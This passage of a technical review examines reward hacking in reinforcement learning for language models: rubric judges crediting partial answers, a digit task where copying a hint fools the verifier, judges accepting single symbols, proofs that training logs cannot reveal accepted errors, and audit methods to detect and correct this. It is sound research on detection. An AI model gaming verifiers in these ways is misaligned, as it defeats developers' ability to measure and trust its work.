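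Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training. Their judges also had no reference answers, and a judge that can compare a final answer with an answer key should be harder to fool with consistent reasoning. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat drift as a hypothesis for verifiers that use references. They do cite direct measurements of drift from a run in which the reference was the policy's own majority answer. The share of correct rewards in that run fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

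### A weak judge and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracks judges during training on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts that a good answer should mention. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately against a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions, and the researchers collected the criteria that the judge credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

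| Judge and subject | Wrong acceptances before training, as a share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The two columns of percentages measure different things. The paper calls the figures from before training false-positive rates, but they are shares of all verdicts, since they add up to 100% with the false negatives and the agreement rate. The exploitation rate is closer to a false discovery rate, restricted to new credits.

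That restriction makes the upward trend harder to interpret. The policy writes a new response at each checkpoint, so some criteria will gain credit by chance. Suppose 100 criteria wrongly gain credit by chance at every checkpoint, while 150 gain it through real improvement at first and only 50 do later on. The exploitation rate would rise from 40% to 67% only because the policy was improving more slowly.

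Other evidence suggests that slower learning isn't the whole explanation. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.277, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Exploitation rose about as much under the weak judge in medical runs with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest policy. However, each configuration had only one training run.

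It's less clear how many of the strong judge's disputed credits were real mistakes, because the panel may be wrong when the two disagree. In a separate test, the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did. Its macro-F1 score, an average of accuracy on passes and fails, was 80.2 in medicine, compared with 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel members.

The kinds of error hardly changed during training. The judges gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or matched the general topic but not the specific point. Each kind made up roughly a third of 53,447 cases, and the mix was similar for both judges. An early audit of these runs could have shown which mistakes to expect but not how common they would become.

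Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with the strong judge, panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and very little to things it should avoid. An audit that checks only whether the judge followed the rubric would miss this failure.

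### How reward rises while correctness falls

Moya and colleagues work out when a growing number of accepted errors reduces correctness. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so each response is correct, wrongly accepted or rejected. Let p be the acceptance rate and q the false discovery rate. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q), and over a small step of training:

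change in correctness = (1 − q) · (change in p) − p · (change in q)

The first part is the gain from accepting more responses, and the second is the loss from more errors among them. Suppose p = 60% and q = 20%. If p rises by one point and q by two, correctness changes by 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 points, even though the reward rises. Under an idealised policy gradient the average reward never falls, so we can't tell from a rising reward which part is larger.

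Whether q grows depends on the sum of the two terms in the gradient condition given earlier. The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. The second term, hack bias, is never negative and grows with q.

A simulation tested this with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each, few enough to calculate every probability exactly. The verifier accepted two thirds of responses at the start.

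| Initial q | Initial leakage | Initial hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | rose |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | rose |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | rose, then fell |
| 30% | +1 | 1.2 | +2.2 | rose briefly, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | fell |

With leakage at −1, q starts to grow if it is above 25%. The three cases that start at q = 30% have the same acceptance rate and the same ρ+ (37.5%), so they would look the same in an audit before training. They differ only in the features of the rejected responses, and this difference determined whether correctness eventually fell.

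A small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, showed the same pattern in an experiment with GRPO. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits but errors earlier on, so copying it earned full reward. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, up from 69.5%, but only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%. All five random seeds showed the same change. Exploitation was easy in this set-up because earlier fine-tuning had taught the model to copy the hint.

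### Why training logs can't reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that the logs alone can never guarantee that someone watching that run will notice the problem, even if the logs include every prompt, response, verdict, probability, gradient and parameter.

The proof compares two training runs that have the same starting policy and random choices and differ only in which responses are correct. Every accepted response is correct in the first run, while some are wrong in the second. Both runs draw the same prompt and sample the same response, so the verifier, which is the same program in both, returns the same verdict. The update depends on that verdict and not on whether the response is correct, so the two policies remain identical. The same argument applies to each later step, so the logs match throughout training.

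An alarm that uses only the logs will therefore go off in both runs or in neither. Its chance of detecting real errors equals its chance of a false alarm, however long the log is. In the digit task, for instance, the logs would be the same if the designer had cared only about the last two digits, and copying the hint would then have been a correct solution.

Even if we know that some accepted responses are wrong, we can't tell which ones from the logs alone. If we swapped which accepted responses were correct and which were incorrect, some would still be wrong and the logs would be the same. Any guess about a particular response would therefore be right in one case and wrong in the other. For the same reason, no adjustment to training based only on the logs can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses.

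Training commonly penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting policy. If K is the average KL divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how far apart they are, the share of responses that are wrong but accepted can change by at most √(K/2). With K = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. The same limit applies to the share that are correct and accepted, so the penalty restrains improvement as well as exploitation.

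The proof assumes that the verifier stays fixed, that training uses no other feedback about correctness, and that both versions of the truth are possible. It also assumes no false negatives, but this isn't essential, because allowing them only adds more possible versions of the truth. In practice, the most important assumption is that nothing else is known about the task. For example, a person who read the digit prompts would see at once that copied hints were wrong. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every possible task, but a monitor could still work well on a particular one.

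The rubric study tested a monitor of this kind that needs no labels while it runs. The monitor samples responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measures how much less likely the policy is to write them without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks. Across the four main runs, its movement towards zero correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap was smallest near the step where the panel's score peaked, although the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

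This doesn't contradict the proof, because the monitor relies on outside knowledge. It assumes the policy writes good answers when it can see the rubric, which the researchers confirmed with their panel. On a task where the policy doesn't understand the rubric, the gap could shrink without any improvement.

### Auditing accepted responses

An audit directly estimates the verifier's false discovery rate at a chosen checkpoint. The auditor samples accepted responses from the current policy, labels them without knowing which checkpoint they came from, and calculates the share that are wrong, with a Wilson interval. Repeating the audit at later checkpoints shows whether the rate has changed.

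The number of labels depends mainly on how small a change the auditor wants to detect. To compare false discovery rates q₁ and q₂, each checkpoint needs roughly this many independent labels:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₂ − q₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 430.

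| Rise in the false discovery rate | Labels per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 5% to 7% | about 2,200 |
| 5% to 10% | about 430 |
| 5% to 20% | about 70 |

These numbers assume one accepted response per prompt. With four per prompt and Xin's correlation of 0.53, the requirement rises from 430 labels to about 1,100, so spreading the sample over many prompts is better. Comparing ten later checkpoints with the first also raises the chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% limit equally among the ten comparisons raises the requirement from 430 labels to about 730.

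A rise in the false discovery rate doesn't necessarily mean the policy is getting worse. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the false discovery rate rises from 5% to 10%, the share of responses that are both correct and accepted still grows from 57% to 72%. At 80% acceptance, that share would fall below 57% only if the false discovery rate passed about 29%. Distinguishing 29% from 5% takes only about 35 labels per checkpoint, so an auditor can catch a serious failure even if detecting small changes would take too many labels.

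False negatives occur only among rejected responses, so measuring them requires labelling a sample of rejected responses as well as accepted ones. Combined with the acceptance rate, the two sets of labels also give an estimate of the policy's overall accuracy.

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of verifiers for robots, propose a cheaper check that uses a panel of verifiers the policy never trained against. At each checkpoint, the panel re-examines responses that the training verifier accepted, and the researchers record the share it rejects. They also suggest comparing the gains between the first and last checkpoints:

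share of the gain that transfers = gain according to the panel / gain according to the training verifier

A value of 1 means that the panel's score rose as much as the reward, and a negative value means that the panel's score fell while the reward rose. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, using true correctness instead of the panel's score gives −28.3 / 29.9, or about −0.95. A panel can still share the training verifier's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that fooled both the judge used in training and the stronger judge used as the standard. Some labels from people or an exact check are therefore still necessary.

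Wan and colleagues also note that any calibration needs repeating as the policy changes. They found no study measuring how far a policy can exploit a learned robot verifier before the verifier's scores stop tracking task performance.

### Using audits to correct training

Audit labels can also change what the policy learns. Moya and colleagues use them to estimate h, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that makes accepted errors more common. If each accepted response has a one in four chance of being audited, each error the audit finds counts four times, so the estimate is right on average. Moving the parameters directly against h can also make correct responses less common, because they share parameters with the errors.

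To reduce this side effect, the method removes the part of h that lies along g, the direction that raises acceptance:

correction = −λ · [h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) · g]

λ sets the strength of the correction. To a first approximation, the correction does not change the acceptance rate. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so lowering the share of accepted errors at a fixed acceptance rate raises the share of accepted correct responses by the same amount. Accepted errors become rarer overall only if the correction lowers their rate by more than the ordinary reward raises it.

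The table shows the results on test prompts in the digit task, averaged over five seeds.

| Training | Correct | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with correction, all accepted responses audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with correction, half audited | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
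| Moving directly against h, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

The result with full auditing is the least surprising, since labelling every accepted response amounts to having a perfect verifier. The result with a quarter audited is more useful, because it took an average of 72 labels per run instead of 293. Removing the part of h along g didn't improve the final result, but it sped up learning. With full auditing, this method reached 85.0% correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for moving directly against h.

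This result is promising, but the test was very favourable because accepted errors were common from the start, most of them probably came from copying the hint, and the labels were always right. If an error appeared once in 10,000 responses, a small audit would usually miss it, and the correction would have no errors to use. Moya and colleagues also didn't test the simplest alternative, setting the reward of each audited error to zero and continuing with ordinary GRPO. That comparison would show how much of the benefit comes from the labels and how much from the method.

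The choice of responses to audit also matters. In simulations with a fixed set of audited responses, the correction left many errors in place when the set covered only a small share of them. Auditing fresh random samples avoids permanently missing the same errors, but with few labels, any single update can still go in the wrong direction. Egashira and colleagues' experiments, which replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some steps, also needed trusted verdicts throughout training.

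### What to report

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a list of what RLVR studies should report. They cite studies to support the verifier-error items as a group, but don't explain each item separately. The reasons for these items can be found in results elsewhere in the survey and in the studies it covers.

| Item on verifier error | Reason to report it |
|---|---|
| ρ+ and ρ−, or J, with an interval | Small audits can give very imprecise rates |
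| Measurement on the policy's own outputs | Constructed tests and other models' responses contain a different mix of errors |
| Measurement at the start and end of training | The mix changes as the policy learns |
| Whether errors are random or systematic | Random errors mostly delay learning, while errors the policy can trigger may cause collapse |
| Separate tests of false positives and false negatives | Verifiers with the same J can lead to different results, and a policy can exploit only false positives |
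| Adversarial tests of judges | Judges that do well on ordinary responses may accept empty ones |
| Share of invalid responses | The treatment of cut-off or unusable responses changes the reward |

The adversarial tests are needed because the failures can be extreme. In one study the survey cites, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases as correct 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. Judges also need to be retested after they are repaired. After researchers trained a judge to reject the exploits they had found, a new search still turned up short strings that it accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

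Measuring at the start and end is a reasonable minimum, but it can't show when an error began to spread, and it misses an error that spreads and then fades. The protocol also omits the false discovery rate. Readers can calculate it if a study reports both error rates and the policy's accuracy at the same checkpoint, but not from J alone.

To help readers interpret these numbers, the protocol also recommends reporting the verifier's exact version, settings and coverage, and an oracle reward next to the training reward. Studies should report both the final and the best checkpoint, since the best one alone can hide a later collapse. Its other recommendations are to use several random seeds and more than one model family, and to include comparison runs that reward responses at random or only for their format.

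Much of the evidence in the survey does not meet this standard. The survey covers 58 studies, found through keyword searches and the reference lists of four papers, so it may have missed work that uses different terms. The studies differ so much in models, budgets and definitions of correctness that Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of effects. Several central results come from a single seed or one pairing of policy and judge. Most tasks are mathematical, few of the trained policies have more than 32 billion parameters, and none of the studies measures verifier errors while training a policy on long tasks with tools.

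The survey's evidence depends most heavily on Qwen models: 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use one. Qwen models have improved even with random rewards, and Qwen2.5-7B learned well at a higher noise level than the one that made Llama-3.1-8B collapse. Some of the survey's findings about tolerance for verifier errors may therefore not apply to language models in general.
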